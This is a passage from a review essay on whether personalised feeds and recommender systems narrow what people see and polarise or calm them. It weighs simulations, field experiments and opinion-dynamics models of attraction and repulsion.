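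### Emotion in real comment sections

Experimental evidence supports the idea behind the simulation better than the simulation itself does. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, 2026) tested how people react to agreeable and disagreeable comments when the number of comments stays the same. In an online survey experiment, 3,868 Americans saw the same three posts about racial justice with either no comments, two supportive comments under each post, or two opposing ones. The comments came from real Facebook users.

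The researchers asked people in the two comment groups how angry and annoyed the comments made them. Compared with supportive comments, opposing comments raised anger and annoyance by more than one standard deviation among Democrats and by about 0.4 standard deviations among independents, but lowered them by about 0.35 among Republicans. Democrats are more likely to support racial justice, so both parties were angrier when the comments went against their own side. A platform that showed each side the comments it agreed with would presumably have angered fewer people.

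This is evidence for the calming effect that Ren and colleagues describe, and missing comments cannot explain it. But the people in Donati and Song's experiment reacted to which side the comments took, and Ren and colleagues' model leaves this reaction out. Its readers respond to a commenter's emotion and not to the opinion, so a cheerful opponent improves Hana's mood as much as a cheerful ally. A better model would let the distance between two people's viewpoints affect the reader's emotion directly.

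The experiment also measured only brief reactions to comments. Its comparison of emotions left out the group that saw no comments, so it cannot show whether agreeable comments calmed people or just angered them less than hostile ones. It did not measure how a whole group's mood changed as people read and answered one another.

Research on advertising found a different pattern. *The Impacts of the Information Cocoon Effect* (2026), published in the Journal of Consumer Behaviour, used data mining and large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to analyse 662,000 comments on 1,128 short video advertisements. Where the cocoon effect was stronger, customers showed more emotional and cognitive engagement but less behavioural engagement. The strength of these relationships varied with product type, influencer type and release time.

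If cocoons mainly made people neutral, we would not expect more emotional engagement. But more engagement is not evidence of anger, since a customer may be emotionally engaged because she loves a pair of shoes. Like-minded groups could be enthusiastic and still have a steady average mood, so the finding fits the claim about stability better than the claim that accurate recommendation makes influential users neutral. The finding also comes from comments on advertisements, where people have less reason to quarrel than they do over politics.

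### What a fair test would change

To test whether similarity calms people, researchers would need to keep the number of visible comments fixed. They could show each simulated reader five comments, chosen at random from all commenters in one version and from the most similar 15 per cent in another. A post would need at least 34 comments for that 15 per cent to contain five people, so researchers would have to make commenting more common than in the present model.

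At first the two versions should produce the same spread. The starting emotions don't depend on viewpoints, so five similar commenters are no more cheerful or neutral on average than five random ones. In both cases the variance after one update would be s²(1 + 1/5)/4, or 0.3 s². If the versions later diverged and everything else was the same, similarity would have caused the difference.

RA also controls people's contacts, so researchers could test the two effects separately by running the simulation with random contacts and filtered comments, then with contacts chosen by similarity and unfiltered comments. A simpler check would be to rerun the original settings but hide the same share of comments at random. If the average became just as steady, hiding comments would be enough to explain the calm. Researchers should also let a post affect readers when it has no visible comments, since otherwise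 any filter strong enough to empty the comment section will look calming.

*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) shows how researchers could measure the results. In its simulation, a language model plays each user, reading posts and then updating its opinion. Simulated users can therefore respond differently to a calm post and an aggressive one that take the same position, which purely numerical models usually cannot do. The study measures polarisation as the variance of opinions and, separately, extremity as the average distance from neutral.

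In their main experiments, average polarisation and extremity were higher with recommendations than without, by up to 0.12. But the recommendations also gave posts more readers, so the amount of exposure changed along with its kind, a problem similar to Ren and colleagues'. Comparing the two ways of choosing those extra readers is fairer, because both add the same number. One picks people with many shared contacts, and the other also takes account of how similar their opinions are. A test of group emotion could use the same design, with emotions in place of opinions and an extra version that adds readers at random.

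Researchers would also need to run each version many times with different starting users, and report how much emotions vary within groups of like-minded people, between those groups, and across all users. Otherwise they could miss a pattern in emotions like the one *The information cocoon paradox* reports among shoppers.

Donati and Song have already run an experiment with real people that held the number of comments fixed and changed only which side the comments took. Participants saw three posts in one sitting. Donati and Song suggest next studying repeated exposure, the effects of ranking, and users' interactions with one another, which is where a calming effect on a whole group would have to appear.

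## Whether more accurate recommenders narrow what people see

In Ren and colleagues' simulation, raising RA always narrows the range of comments people see, because the RA setting controls that range. In working recommenders, engineers measure accuracy and variety separately, so researchers can test whether the two are linked. Critics of personalised feeds expect a link because a recommender that better predicts what people like can show them more of it. Dahlgren relies on the same link in arguing that algorithms predict people's preferences too poorly to trap them in a bubble.

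### Why accuracy and variety seem to conflict

*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) uses an example from the Netflix researcher Harald Steck. A viewer watches romances 70 per cent of the time and action films 30 per cent of the time. If a service can show her ten films and scores each one separately, it will offer ten romances, because each romance has a 70 per cent chance of being the right genre on a given night and each action film has only a 30 per cent chance. That is also the most accurate list by a measure such as precision.

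But she will watch only one film tonight, so what matters to her is the best film on the list. In Peng and colleagues' model, a film of the wrong genre is worth nothing to her. A film of the right genre has a value that the service cannot predict, because it does not know which romance she will love. Suppose these values average 1 and follow an exponential distribution, in which most are modest and a few are high. The best of n films is then worth 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n on average, which gives the two lists these values:

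ten romances: 0.7 × 2.929 = 2.050

seven romances and three action films: 0.7 × 2.593 + 0.3 × 1.833 = 2.365

The mixed list is better because an eighth romance adds little to the first seven, while a third action film helps on the nights when she wants action. No other split of the ten places does better. The ideal mix depends on how the values are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best long list is about 60 per cent romance. If a few films are far better than the rest, it is worth searching more of the favourite genre, so the best list is less varied.

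Part of the conflict between accuracy and diversity comes from accuracy measures that count every recommended item as if the user will consume it. That assumption is wrong when someone is choosing one film for the evening, but closer to the truth on a short-video app, where people watch dozens of clips in a row.

Better predictions can also make recommendations more varied. Suppose the viewer watches romances on weekdays and action films at weekends. A crude recommender that suggests one film a night always picks a romance, so it gets the genre right on five nights out of seven. A more accurate one detects the weekend pattern and gets the genre right every night, so it recommends both genres.

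### News recommenders over repeated rounds

Wang and colleagues ran seven news recommenders through many rounds of recommendation, using click records from MIND, a Microsoft News dataset with a million users and 20 topics, and Adressa, a smaller Norwegian dataset with 19 topics. For each user, they measured the number and entropy of topics in the top twenty stories. They also simulated users' clicks and recorded how often a clicked story was on a topic the user had clicked on before.

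For groups, they linked each user to the stories that the user had clicked on, then used software to find communities, which are clusters of users and stories with many links among them. They measured density, the share of possible links between a community's users and stories that actually exist, and openness:

openness = (links leaving the community − links inside it) / (links leaving it + links inside it)

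Openness runs from −1, when no link leaves the community, to 1, when every link does.

With most of the recommenders, the lists covered fewer topics as the rounds went on, while communities became denser and less open. For a recommender called NRMS, most of the narrowing for individual users happened in the first ten rounds. But the recommenders differed considerably, as four of the seven show:

| Recommender | Topics in top 20 (MIND) | Openness (MIND) | Topics in top 20 (Adressa) | Openness (Adressa) |
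|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAML | 4.56 | 0.15 | 4.03 | 0.23 |
| NRMS | 5.05 | 0.34 | 4.95 | 0.61 |
| LSTUR | 6.06 | 0.69 | 4.22 | 0.57 |
| DKN | 7.40 | 0.93 | 5.13 | 0.82 |

Wang and colleagues attribute NAML's narrow lists to its detailed modelling of each story's title, text and topic, which helps it focus on a user's known interests. DKN also uses a knowledge graph, a database of how people, places and other things are related, and this may lead it from one topic to another. LSTUR combines a user's long-term tastes with recent clicks, which seems to have kept its lists varied on MIND but not on Adressa, which covers only a week. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them by removing the features one at a time.

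The topic counts are safer to rely on than the entropies. A list of twenty stories can have an entropy of at most log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, but the study reports subcategory entropies of 4.42 for LSTUR and 4.68 for DKN.

Wang and colleagues do not report each recommender's accuracy, so their results cannot show whether NAML was more accurate than DKN or just narrower. They compared the recommendations with users' earlier clicks, but not with recommendations that ignored users' tastes.

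Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) did include such a comparison in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*. They simulated two years of shopping on Amazon and listening on Last.fm, a music service, with eight recommenders. In different runs, users never, sometimes or always picked from the recommendations. The researchers measured how evenly each user's purchases or plays were spread over the items that user had consumed.

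Consumption became less even over the two years in every case, including when users ignored the recommendations completely. On Last.fm, users who relied more on recommendations ended up with much more even listening, while on Amazon the differences were small. A decline over repeated rounds therefore does not by itself show that the recommender caused it. However, some of the narrowing without recommendations was built into the simulation, because 40 per cent of the options that users considered on their own were things they had often consumed before.

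In Barlacchi and colleagues' results, the most accurate recommenders were not consistently the narrowest. On Last.fm, a simple method called ItemKNN was among the most accurate and did the most to even out people's listening. On Amazon, the three recommenders that most strongly pushed users towards the same popular items were not among the most accurate. However, evenness doesn't measure breadth, since someone who plays the same ten songs equally often scores as perfectly even.

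Newer and larger recommenders don't necessarily show people a narrower range of items either. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* simulated shoppers on Amazon over 15 rounds, with a language model playing each shopper. Two of the four recommenders were generative, meaning they write out a code for the next item piece by piece instead of scoring every item in the catalogue. Their lists generally lost variety more slowly than those of the two older designs. By the last round on office products, two shoppers' lists shared on average 22 per cent of their combined items under SASRec, an older recommender, and 6 per cent under OneRec, a generative one.

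On toys and games, the largest version of OneRec also kept using about twice as many of its broadest codes as the smallest did. Still, all four recommenders increasingly concentrated on popular items. The study did not compare their accuracy. It ran each setting only once, using simulated shoppers that the researchers had not checked against real ones.

### Bubble Escape Potential

A narrow feed may be what its user wants, so Feng, Xu and colleagues measured how much a feed changes when the user tries to broaden it. They call this Bubble Escape Potential (BEP) in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2026).

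The researchers first trained a recommender on the records of 1,000 real users. They then had a language model imitate 200 of those users, based on summaries of their tastes. In one simulation, they told all 200 simulated users to explore by choosing some items that did not match their tastes. In the other, they told the same 200 to follow the recommender, choosing a few of its top suggestions first and then whatever suited them. Each simulation had eight rounds, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the simulated users' choices as they went.

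In each round, they counted the categories in each user's recommendations, added up the counts and compared the two simulations:

escape ratio = total categories shown to explorers / total categories shown to followers

BEP is the average of this ratio over the eight rounds. If, in every round, explorers each saw 12 categories and followers each saw 10, BEP would be 1.2. A score of 1 would mean exploring made no difference to the variety of the feed, so a lower score means a bubble harder to leave.

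The researchers tested five recommenders and a random one on films and books. To measure accuracy, they hid the last item that each real user had chosen and checked whether it appeared in the recommender's top twenty. On films, a recommender called TiCoSeRec succeeded for 25.7 per cent of users and had a BEP of 1.24. Random recommendations succeeded for 0.1 per cent and had a BEP of 1.35. More accurate recommenders tended to have a lower BEP on both films and books. The recommenders with the lowest BEP were those that rely heavily on the order of a user's recent choices.

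Feng and colleagues conclude that recommenders face a dilemma between accuracy and escape. Their result supports the critics, but the score for random recommendations is puzzling. Random recommendations don't depend on what users do, so explorers and followers should get equally varied suggestions and BEP should be close to 1.

This is probably because the researchers also made explorers the most active users and followers the least active. Explorers who look through more pages will see more categories whatever the recommender does. If that is the reason, BEP partly measures how many new categories a user finds by browsing for longer. An accurate recommender would do worse on this because its later pages contain more of the same. That is a form of narrowing, but it doesn't show that the recommender ignores users who try to change their feeds. Researchers could test for that by having both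 groups look at the same number of pages.

BEP also doesn't measure how varied the feed is overall. A recommender that shows explorers six categories and followers five scores 1.2, the same as one that shows explorers twelve and followers ten.

### A year of short videos

*An Exploratory Study of Information Cocoon on Short-form Video Platform* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2022) followed 569,975 people who joined the Chinese video app Kuaishou on 1 January 2021. It used a year of records from the two main pages where the app recommends videos. Three of the researchers worked for Kuaishou.

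The variety of topics that people saw and watched rose for about two months. After that it mostly fell, although entropy, a measure of variety, held steady among the most active users. People watched a less varied mix of topics than the app showed them.

Li and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of recommended videos that a user watched, and compared it with how evenly the user's viewing was spread across topics. Across all users, the correlation was −0.052, where 0 means no relationship and −1 would mean that users with more accurate recommendations always had less even viewing. When they compared each user's accuracy and evenness from day to day, the correlations also clustered around zero. They concluded that more accurate personalisation does not necessarily go with more severe cocoons.

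This is the largest study of real people to compare the two directly, but it can't rule out that accuracy narrows feeds. Li and colleagues compared how well the same app served different people, rather than comparing better and worse recommenders. Some people will watch almost anything, like Ben, who clicked on every decent post about his five interests. They make the recommender look accurate and watch a wide range of videos, which could hide a narrowing effect among everyone else. The measure of evenness also ignores how many topics someone watches. A person who divides her time equally between three topics gets the same top score as one who divides it equally between thirty.

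Another result from Li and colleagues suggests that better predictions could have widened some feeds. They compared the variety of accounts that people had found and followed without the recommender, for example through search, with the variety of videos that the same people watched on the recommended pages. The two were unrelated, with a correlation of 0.004. Li and colleagues inferred that the recommender was missing some of people's interests. If so, a better model of those users could have offered them more topics.

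### Links that lead back to the same pages

Recommended links can also keep readers in a small part of a website, even when the links aren't based on any information about the readers. *Information Cocoons in Online Navigation* (Hou et al., final version 2023) examined the recommended links on the pages of two scientific journals, Science and PNAS, and of Kindle books on Amazon. It defines a cocoon strictly, as a set of pages in which a reader can get from any page to any other but no link leads out. If the pages of three novels recommend only those three novels, a reader who follows these links from one will never reach a fourth.

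The researchers simulated readers who clicked links at random, as many times as there were pages in the network. If the links had been random, a reader would have seen about 63 per cent of the pages. On all three real networks, readers saw less than 1 per cent. Cocoons contained 9 per cent of the Amazon books but received 96 per cent of the visits.

When the researchers shuffled the links but kept the number pointing to each page the same, coverage rose almost to the level for random links, so popular pages were not responsible for the low coverage. They think the cause is similarity itself. If one book is among the closest matches for another, the reverse is usually true, and two books that both resemble a third tend to resemble each other. Software that links each book only to its closest matches will therefore create some groups of books that link only to one another.

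Real readers can also search, go back or open a different page, so they are much less trapped than the simulated ones. The study counted pages rather than topics, but pages linked by a recommendation tend to cover similar topics. The proportion of title words in common was about seven times as high for pairs of Science articles linked by a recommendation as for other pairs.

Hou and colleagues then built similar networks from records of people's choices of games, films and other items. Each simulated reader started at an item that a real user had chosen, and accuracy was the share of that user's other choices that the reader went on to reach. Picking links at random from a larger pool of similar items let readers reach more of the network and improved accuracy, except on very short journeys. The closest matches are best for the next click, but a reader who follows them for long keeps returning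 to the same items. Whether accuracy conflicts with variety can therefore depend on how many clicks ahead the researcher looks.

### Adding variety to recommendations

If accuracy forced feeds to be narrow, making them more varied should cost a lot of accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested five remedies on news recommenders. On MIND, these changed the results for NRMS as follows:

| Remedy | How it works | Entropy | Openness |
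|---|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | Now and then picks a story at random | +11% | +23% |
| Diversity penalty | Penalises similar stories in one list during training | +5% | +5% |
| Long-term attention | Stops recent clicks from outweighing older tastes | 0% | +11% |
| Community re-ranking | Raises stories from communities with few places in the list | +37% | +27% |
| Community penalty | Lowers stories from communities with many places | +1% | +10% |

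Standard measures of accuracy changed by about 2 per cent, so two lists can be almost equally accurate yet differ by more than a third in topic entropy. The remedies worked less well on Adressa, where community re-ranking raised entropy by about 3 per cent. The diversity penalty and the long-term remedy made communities there 9 and 20 per cent less open, respectively. A platform would therefore need to test a remedy on its own users.

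In November 2020, Hou and colleagues tried their larger pool of similar items on iQiyi, one of China's biggest video sites. For a week, one part of the recommender gave 5 per cent of users five videos picked at random from the ten closest matches, instead of always the top five. The small change did not put viewers off, as these users played 73.22 per cent of the recommended videos they clicked on, compared with 73.12 per cent for everyone else, and their average playing time was almost the same. The researchers did not report whether these users watched a wider range of videos, which was the point of the remedy.

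Feng and colleagues found that a little randomness made bubbles harder to escape, as measured by their BEP score. They replaced between 10 and 90 per cent of two recommenders' suggestions with random ones. BEP was lowest when they replaced about 30 per cent. It rose above its original level only when they replaced more than about 70 per cent, and by then the recommendations were much less accurate.

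The way BEP is calculated could explain why that finding seems to contradict the other two studies. Suppose random items add two categories to everyone's feed, raising the number explorers see from 12 to 14 and the number followers see from 10 to 12. BEP drops from 1.20 to 1.17 even though both groups see more categories. Feng and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that mild randomness helps people who are trying to change their feeds, but it isn't evidence that randomness narrows what they see.

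### How far accuracy can stand in for narrowness

These studies measured different kinds of narrowing, and only half of them included a comparison without personalisation:

| Study | What counted as narrow | Comparison without personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Few topics, and clicks that stay within a community | None |
| Barlacchi and colleagues | Uneven consumption, and different people choosing the same items | Simulated users who ignored recommendations |
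| *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* | Few product categories, and similar lists for different people | None |
| Feng and colleagues | Little extra variety for users who explore | Random recommendations |
| Li and colleagues | Few topics, or viewing concentrated on some of them | None |
| Hou and colleagues | Few pages within reach | Random links |

None of them measured the variety of news sources or political viewpoints, so their results cannot establish whether a more accurate recommender would show Ana fewer opinions she disagrees with. Critics worry most about this kind of narrowing.

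A recommender's accuracy is a poor guide to how narrow a range of topics and items it shows. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that the most accurate recommenders can produce the feeds that are hardest to broaden. But accuracy and variety were almost unrelated on Kuaishou, and Wang and colleagues made news lists much more varied with almost no loss of accuracy. Platforms and regulators need to measure variety directly to know how narrow feeds are.

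## Whether meeting opposing views calms people or provokes them

Platforms can often make a feed more varied without losing much accuracy, but whether they should depends on how people react to the added posts. Suppose Ana's feed about immigration has become almost entirely one-sided, and the platform adds ten posts a week from the other side. If those posts win her over a little, her old feed was helping to keep the two sides apart. But the posts could instead put her off so much that her views become more extreme, which would mean the old feed was protecting her from that.

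Ren and colleagues' simulation cannot show whether opposing views calm people or provoke them, because its readers take on the emotions of the people they encounter and nobody's views repel them. Some models of opinion include repulsion, and in several of those a cocoon slows or limits extremism. To know whether real cocoons do the same, researchers have to find out how people respond to views far from their own.

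### Attraction, indifference and repulsion

Most of these models treat an opinion as a number, for example from −1 (strongly against a policy) to 1 (strongly in favour). When someone with opinion x meets someone with opinion x′, the new opinion is

new x = x + w × (x′ − x)

The first person moves towards the second if the weight w is positive (attraction), moves away if it is negative (repulsion), and stays put if it is zero. In the simplest models, w is the same small positive number however much two people disagree. In "bounded confidence" models, w drops to zero when two people disagree by more than a certain amount. *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (Chuang and Rogers, 2023) traces these models to the idea that people are more receptive to views like their own. Other models add a second limit, beyond which w becomes negative.

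Araújo (2026), in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, combines all three responses. People attract each other if their opinions are less than 0.3 apart, ignore each other between 0.3 and 0.9, and repel each other from 0.9 upwards, with 0.4 times the strength of attraction. Suppose Kofi mildly favours a policy, at 0.2, and a single post can move him a tenth of the way towards an opinion he finds attractive:

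| Opinion in the post | Distance from Kofi | Response | Kofi's new opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | Attraction | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | Indifference | 0.20 |
| −0.8 | 1.0 | Repulsion | 0.24 |

The post by a strong opponent makes Kofi more favourable to the policy than the post by a moderate ally does. If people really respond this way, showing Kofi more posts from the other side will strengthen the view he already has.

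Attraction, in which people move their opinions towards those they encounter, cannot by itself make a population more extreme. An average never lies outside the range of the opinions being averaged, so nobody can move beyond the most extreme opinions already held. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, proved that repeated averaging never polarises people, even if they listen almost entirely to others like themselves. To get polarisation, they had to add biased assimilation, in which people read mixed evidence as support for what they already believed. A cocoon whose members only average their opinions will therefore keep groups apart without widening the gap between them.

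Critics of personalised feeds usually have a different process in mind, called reinforcement. If two people who both stand at 0.5 exchange views, attraction leaves them where they are, but reinforcement moves both towards 1. The pooling of arguments that Sunstein described works this way.

### Why the same filter can polarise or protect

Mäs and Bischofberger (2015) found that whether personalisation increases polarisation depends on which of these rules people follow. *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2022) explains why. In models with reinforcement, personalisation increases polarisation because it brings together people who push one another towards the extremes. In models with attraction and repulsion, it reduces polarisation, since people seldom meet anyone whose views are distant enough to repel them, and those at the extremes mostly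 meet slightly more moderate people, who gradually pull them back.

The two kinds of model therefore lead to contradictory advice for a platform. Keijzer and Mäs add that real people may follow a mixture of the rules, and that there are too many possible mixtures for theory alone to pick one. They also warn against assuming that a weak filter must have a weak effect. When people change their opinions, they change what their friends hear, so a small increase in like-minded contact could tip a network already close to splitting.

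Keijzer and Mäs then worked with Andreas Flache on *Polarization on Social Media* (2024), which shows how much can depend on the point where attraction turns into repulsion. Its simulation has 50 users with opinions between 0 and 1. At each step, one of them receives a message from somebody picked at random from those with the closest opinions, much as Ren and colleagues' program picks new contacts. The weight falls steadily with distance:

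w = 1 − γ × (distance between the two opinions)

With γ at 2, for example, attraction turns into repulsion at a distance of 1/2, or half the scale.

When users could hear only from a small group of similar people, changing this threshold made little difference unless it was very low. Members of each group came to agree, and the groups settled fairly close to one another. When users could hear from about 80 per cent of the others, the whole population reached agreement if the threshold was high and split into two camps at opposite ends of the scale if it was low. Small bubbles prevented general agreement, but they also kept the population from splitting into extreme camps unless people were very easily repelled.

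### How a feed controls contact between two camps

Araújo works out what this means for three designs of feed. The model has 200 people, each with ten slots for others whose posts the platform shows. In the main comparison, 60 per cent of the influence on people's opinions comes through the platform and the rest from people who are physically near them. The platform keeps refilling the slots, and its chance of choosing someone depends on a function E(Δ), where Δ is the distance between that person's opinion and the user's:

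- A neutral feed ignores opinions, so E(Δ) = 1.
- A similarity feed prefers people who agree with the user, with E(Δ) = e^(−4Δ).
- A controversy feed prefers people about 0.8 away, with E(Δ) = e^(−(Δ − 0.8)²/0.08).

Araújo first ran versions of the model without repulsion. When people moved around little and had no online contacts, they settled into about seven clusters of opinion. Random online links reduced this to three or four, because they connected people who could persuade each other but would never have met. With a similarity feed, people saw hardly any disagreement while the population stayed divided. This is the echo chamber that critics describe, and in these versions of the model a neutral feed is the remedy.

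Repulsion reverses the ranking. People soon form two camps, which the mathematics places at opinions y and −y. The distance between the camps is 2y, and people in the same camp are at distance 0 from one another. On average, the share of a user's slots that goes to the other camp is

p(y) = E(2y) / [E(0) + E(2y)]

When y is 0.5, the camps are 1 apart. For the neutral feed, p is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. For the similarity feed, p is e^(−4)/(1 + e^(−4)), or about 0.018, so fewer than two slots in a hundred show the other side. For the controversy feed, p is over 0.999.

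Once the camps are at least 0.9 apart, every post from the other side pushes people outwards, and the camps move at a speed of

dy/dt = 2αλη × p(y) × y

Here α is the overall rate at which people change their minds (1 in the model), λ is the platform's share of influence (0.6) and η is the strength of repulsion (0.4). Posts from a person's own camp have no effect in this equation, because everyone in the camp already agrees. At y = 0.5 the speed is 0.24 × p, so the neutral feed drives the camps apart about 28 times as fast as the similarity feed.

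The last column below gives the mean extremity (people's average distance from 0) at the end of the full simulation. It would be 1 if everyone were at one end of the scale or the other.

| Feed | Share on the other camp at y = 0.5 | Speed at y = 0.5 | Share on the other camp at y = 0.95 | Final mean extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Similarity | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.79 |
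| Controversy | 0.999 | 0.24 | 0.0008 | 0.95 |

The controversy feed separates the camps fastest at first, then almost stops. Once the camps are 1.9 apart, a user's opponents are further from the feed's target distance of 0.8 than the user's allies are, so the feed shows mostly allies. The neutral feed keeps separating them without slowing down, and its users end up at the extremes even though half of what they see comes from the other side. Ranking the three feeds by exposure diversity would have made it look the healthiest.

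The similarity feed only delays extremism. In the two-camp equation, the camps move in the same direction with either feed, but going from 0.6 to 1 takes about 2 units of time with a neutral feed and about 850 with a similarity feed. The simulation ran for 80. Opinions began evenly spread over the scale, which put the starting level at about 0.5, so even the similarity feed's 0.79 is a large increase. A platform could not use this result to claim that its cocoon calmed anyone. The numbers also represent opinions, not emotions, and how extreme a person's view is doesn't determine how angry they are.

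The three feeds ranked in the same order when Araújo varied the strength of repulsion and the level of disagreement that triggered it, although the gaps between them shrank when that level was higher. Araújo did not fit the model to data on real users, and describes repulsion as a contested mechanism and the model as a way to explore its consequences.

The two-camp equation also leaves out moderates, who can change the effect of a wider feed. *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (Donkers and Ziegler, 2025) simulates a network of 50 users. A language model writes their posts, and a formula with attraction and repulsion updates their opinions. One experiment put a few extremists among a large majority of near-neutral users. With three to six extremists, a feed that recommended mostly posts from outside each user's network reduced polarisation, because users discovered how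 many moderates there were. With seven or more, the feed only slowed polarisation.

When Donkers and Ziegler varied how separate the two communities were at the start, extremists had the most influence at intermediate levels of mixing. Complete separation kept them from reaching the other community, and complete mixing drowned them out. The fact that opposing views can repel people therefore doesn't justify cocoons in general. A wider feed may do harm if it shows people their fiercest opponents, but may do good if it shows them the quiet majority.

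### How networks divide without repulsion

Some models produce division from attraction alone. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) simulates 500 users who move towards posts within 0.45 of their own opinion and ignore the rest. They can also unfollow someone they disagree with and follow the author of a recommended post they like. One recommender picks the posts closest to the user's opinion, and another picks posts by people who share many contacts with the user.

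With the opinion-based recommender, the network separated into like-minded groups before opinions moved far apart. Polarisation (opinions gathering into distinct groups, whether or not they reach the ends of the scale) came later across the whole population than with the contact-based recommender, but was stronger in the end. Zhao and colleagues found that reposting made polarisation worse by amplifying small differences of opinion that would otherwise have had no effect, even though it carried posts to people who did not follow the author and so might have linked the groups.

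Araújo's two-camp equation and Zhao and colleagues' model make opposite assumptions about the effect of distant opinions, but in both, a similarity-based feed delays polarisation. In Araújo's equation, the feed eventually leads to the same outcome as the other feeds, whereas in Zhao and colleagues' model it leads to a worse one. Under either model, a platform that tested such a feed for a few weeks might conclude that it was safe.

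In *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022), Petter Törnberg proposed another way that contact with distant people can deepen hostility, even if no one is repelled by opposing opinions. People differ in religion, taste and where they live, as well as in party. In a small community these differences cut across one another, so two neighbours who vote differently may go to the same church. Törnberg's model suggests that contact beyond the local community lines the differences up with party, until political opponents have little in common. If Törnberg is right, social media deepens hostility partly by taking people out of their local bubbles.

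People can also sort themselves by choosing whom to follow. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small platform for 500 artificial users, with personalities based on an American election survey. A language model decided what each user posted and reposted, and whom they followed. The users divided sharply by party, with only about 8 per cent of follows crossing between groups. The average score was −0.84 on an index that runs from −1 (everyone follows only their own group) to 1 (everyone follows only other groups).

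Larooij and Törnberg conclude that division can arise without a recommendation algorithm. Their basic platform did use a simple one, which filled half of each user's timeline with popular posts by people the user did not follow. But division was no weaker when they showed those posts in chronological order, so popularity ranking was not the cause. Promoting posts from the other party also helped little, because users still engaged mainly with their own side. Promoting posts that software rated as empathetic and well reasoned helped most, raising the share of follows that crossed between groups to about 13 per cent.

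The result concerns who follows whom, so it cannot show whether opposing posts move people's opinions toward the views in those posts or away from them. The artificial users may also be more partisan than real ones, since a language model told that a user is a Republican may reproduce a stereotype. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge this risk of bias.

### Experiments with opposing views

The best-known evidence that opposing views can repel people comes from a Twitter experiment that Christopher Bail and colleagues reported in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018). For a month, Democrats and Republicans followed a bot that retweeted politicians, opinion leaders, media organisations and others from the opposing side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became substantially more conservative. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the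 change was small enough to be due to chance.

The experiment ran on a real platform for a month, much longer than most experiments last. Its result counts against the view that opposing posts are enough to moderate people. But it does not isolate the effect of distance between opinions, which triggers repulsion in the models. The messages came from prominent people and organisations on the other side, so Republicans may have reacted to who was speaking, or to the tone, more than to how far the opinions were from their own. A rule based on distance alone also does not explain why the two parties would respond differently, as Araújo recognises. Other field experiments with opposing content have reduced hostility towards the other party or left opinions unchanged.

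Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of distance between opinions, and they have found little repulsion. In *Discrepancy and disliking do not induce negative opinion shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016), neither strong disagreement with others nor dislike of them made participants shift their opinions away. But laboratory experiments may be poorly suited to detecting repulsion. *Polarization on Social Media* points out that groups of students may not disagree enough to repel one another, and that people have little reason to react against a view on something trivial.

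Keijzer, Mäs and Flache tried to avoid both problems. They used Facebook advertisements to recruit 199 people in the Netherlands with an interest in politics, many of whom had strong opinions. Participants marked their views on development aid and on tax deals with multinationals on a sliding scale, read a short argument for or against each, and marked their views again.

On average, people moved towards the arguments they read, but less so the further they judged an argument to be from their own view. The fitted curve crossed from attraction to repulsion at a distance of about 80 per cent of the scale, so on a scale from 0 to 100, someone at 10 would move away only from an argument they placed at 90 or above. Even this is uncertain, because a simpler statistical model that ignored distance fitted the data about equally well. The researchers call their evidence for repulsion weak.

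The wording had a clearer effect. Some versions of the arguments appealed to fairness and avoiding harm, which tend to matter most to people on the left, and others to loyalty, authority and purity, which appeal more to the right. When the wording suited a reader's politics, the fitted model predicted that the reader would move towards the argument, however far it was from their own position. It predicted that a reader at the far right of the scale would move away from an argument about harm and fairness, even one close to their own position. People may be put off more by signs that an argument comes from the other side than by the position it takes. In a follow-up a week later, though, the wording no longer made a clear difference, while the shift towards the arguments had, if anything, grown.

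A second study, with 272 people, used short statements written by participants in the first, which are closer to what people see on a real feed. The researchers found no detectable difference in opinion change between people who read these statements and people who read nothing.

They then put the estimates from the first study into their simulation. The more people the users could hear from, the less they polarised, because users met opinions distant enough to repel them too rarely to outweigh attraction. Of these feed simulations, only this one uses a measured response to opposing arguments, and its results favour wider feeds. If the second study is the better guide, however, ordinary posts hardly change anyone's opinion, and neither a cocoon nor a wider feed would make much difference.

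### Opinion shifts outside the laboratory

Studies that follow people's opinions without intervening have given more support to repulsion. According to Gezha and Kozitsin (2026), in *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*, laboratory experiments typically confirm attraction, while observations of online networks support indifference and repulsion when opinions are further apart.

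*Opinion Dynamics of Online Social Network Users* (2020), a large study of this kind, found that the more users differed from their friends, the more likely they were to move further away from them, and the larger those moves were. Repulsion would produce this pattern, but the study also shows how it could arise without any influence from friends. For instance, a man who reads a partisan news site every day may already differ from his friends because of the site, and then drift further from them for the same reason, regardless of what they post.

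Researchers can reduce this problem by tracking both friendships and opinions over time. Tang, Snijders and Flache did this in 2025 and found support for repulsion. However, Araújo notes that their data concerned adolescents' taste in clothes, and that a simulation using their estimates produced only a little polarisation. Rejecting clothes because of who wears them is not much like changing one's mind about a political issue such as immigration.

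### What like-minded and polarised company does to people

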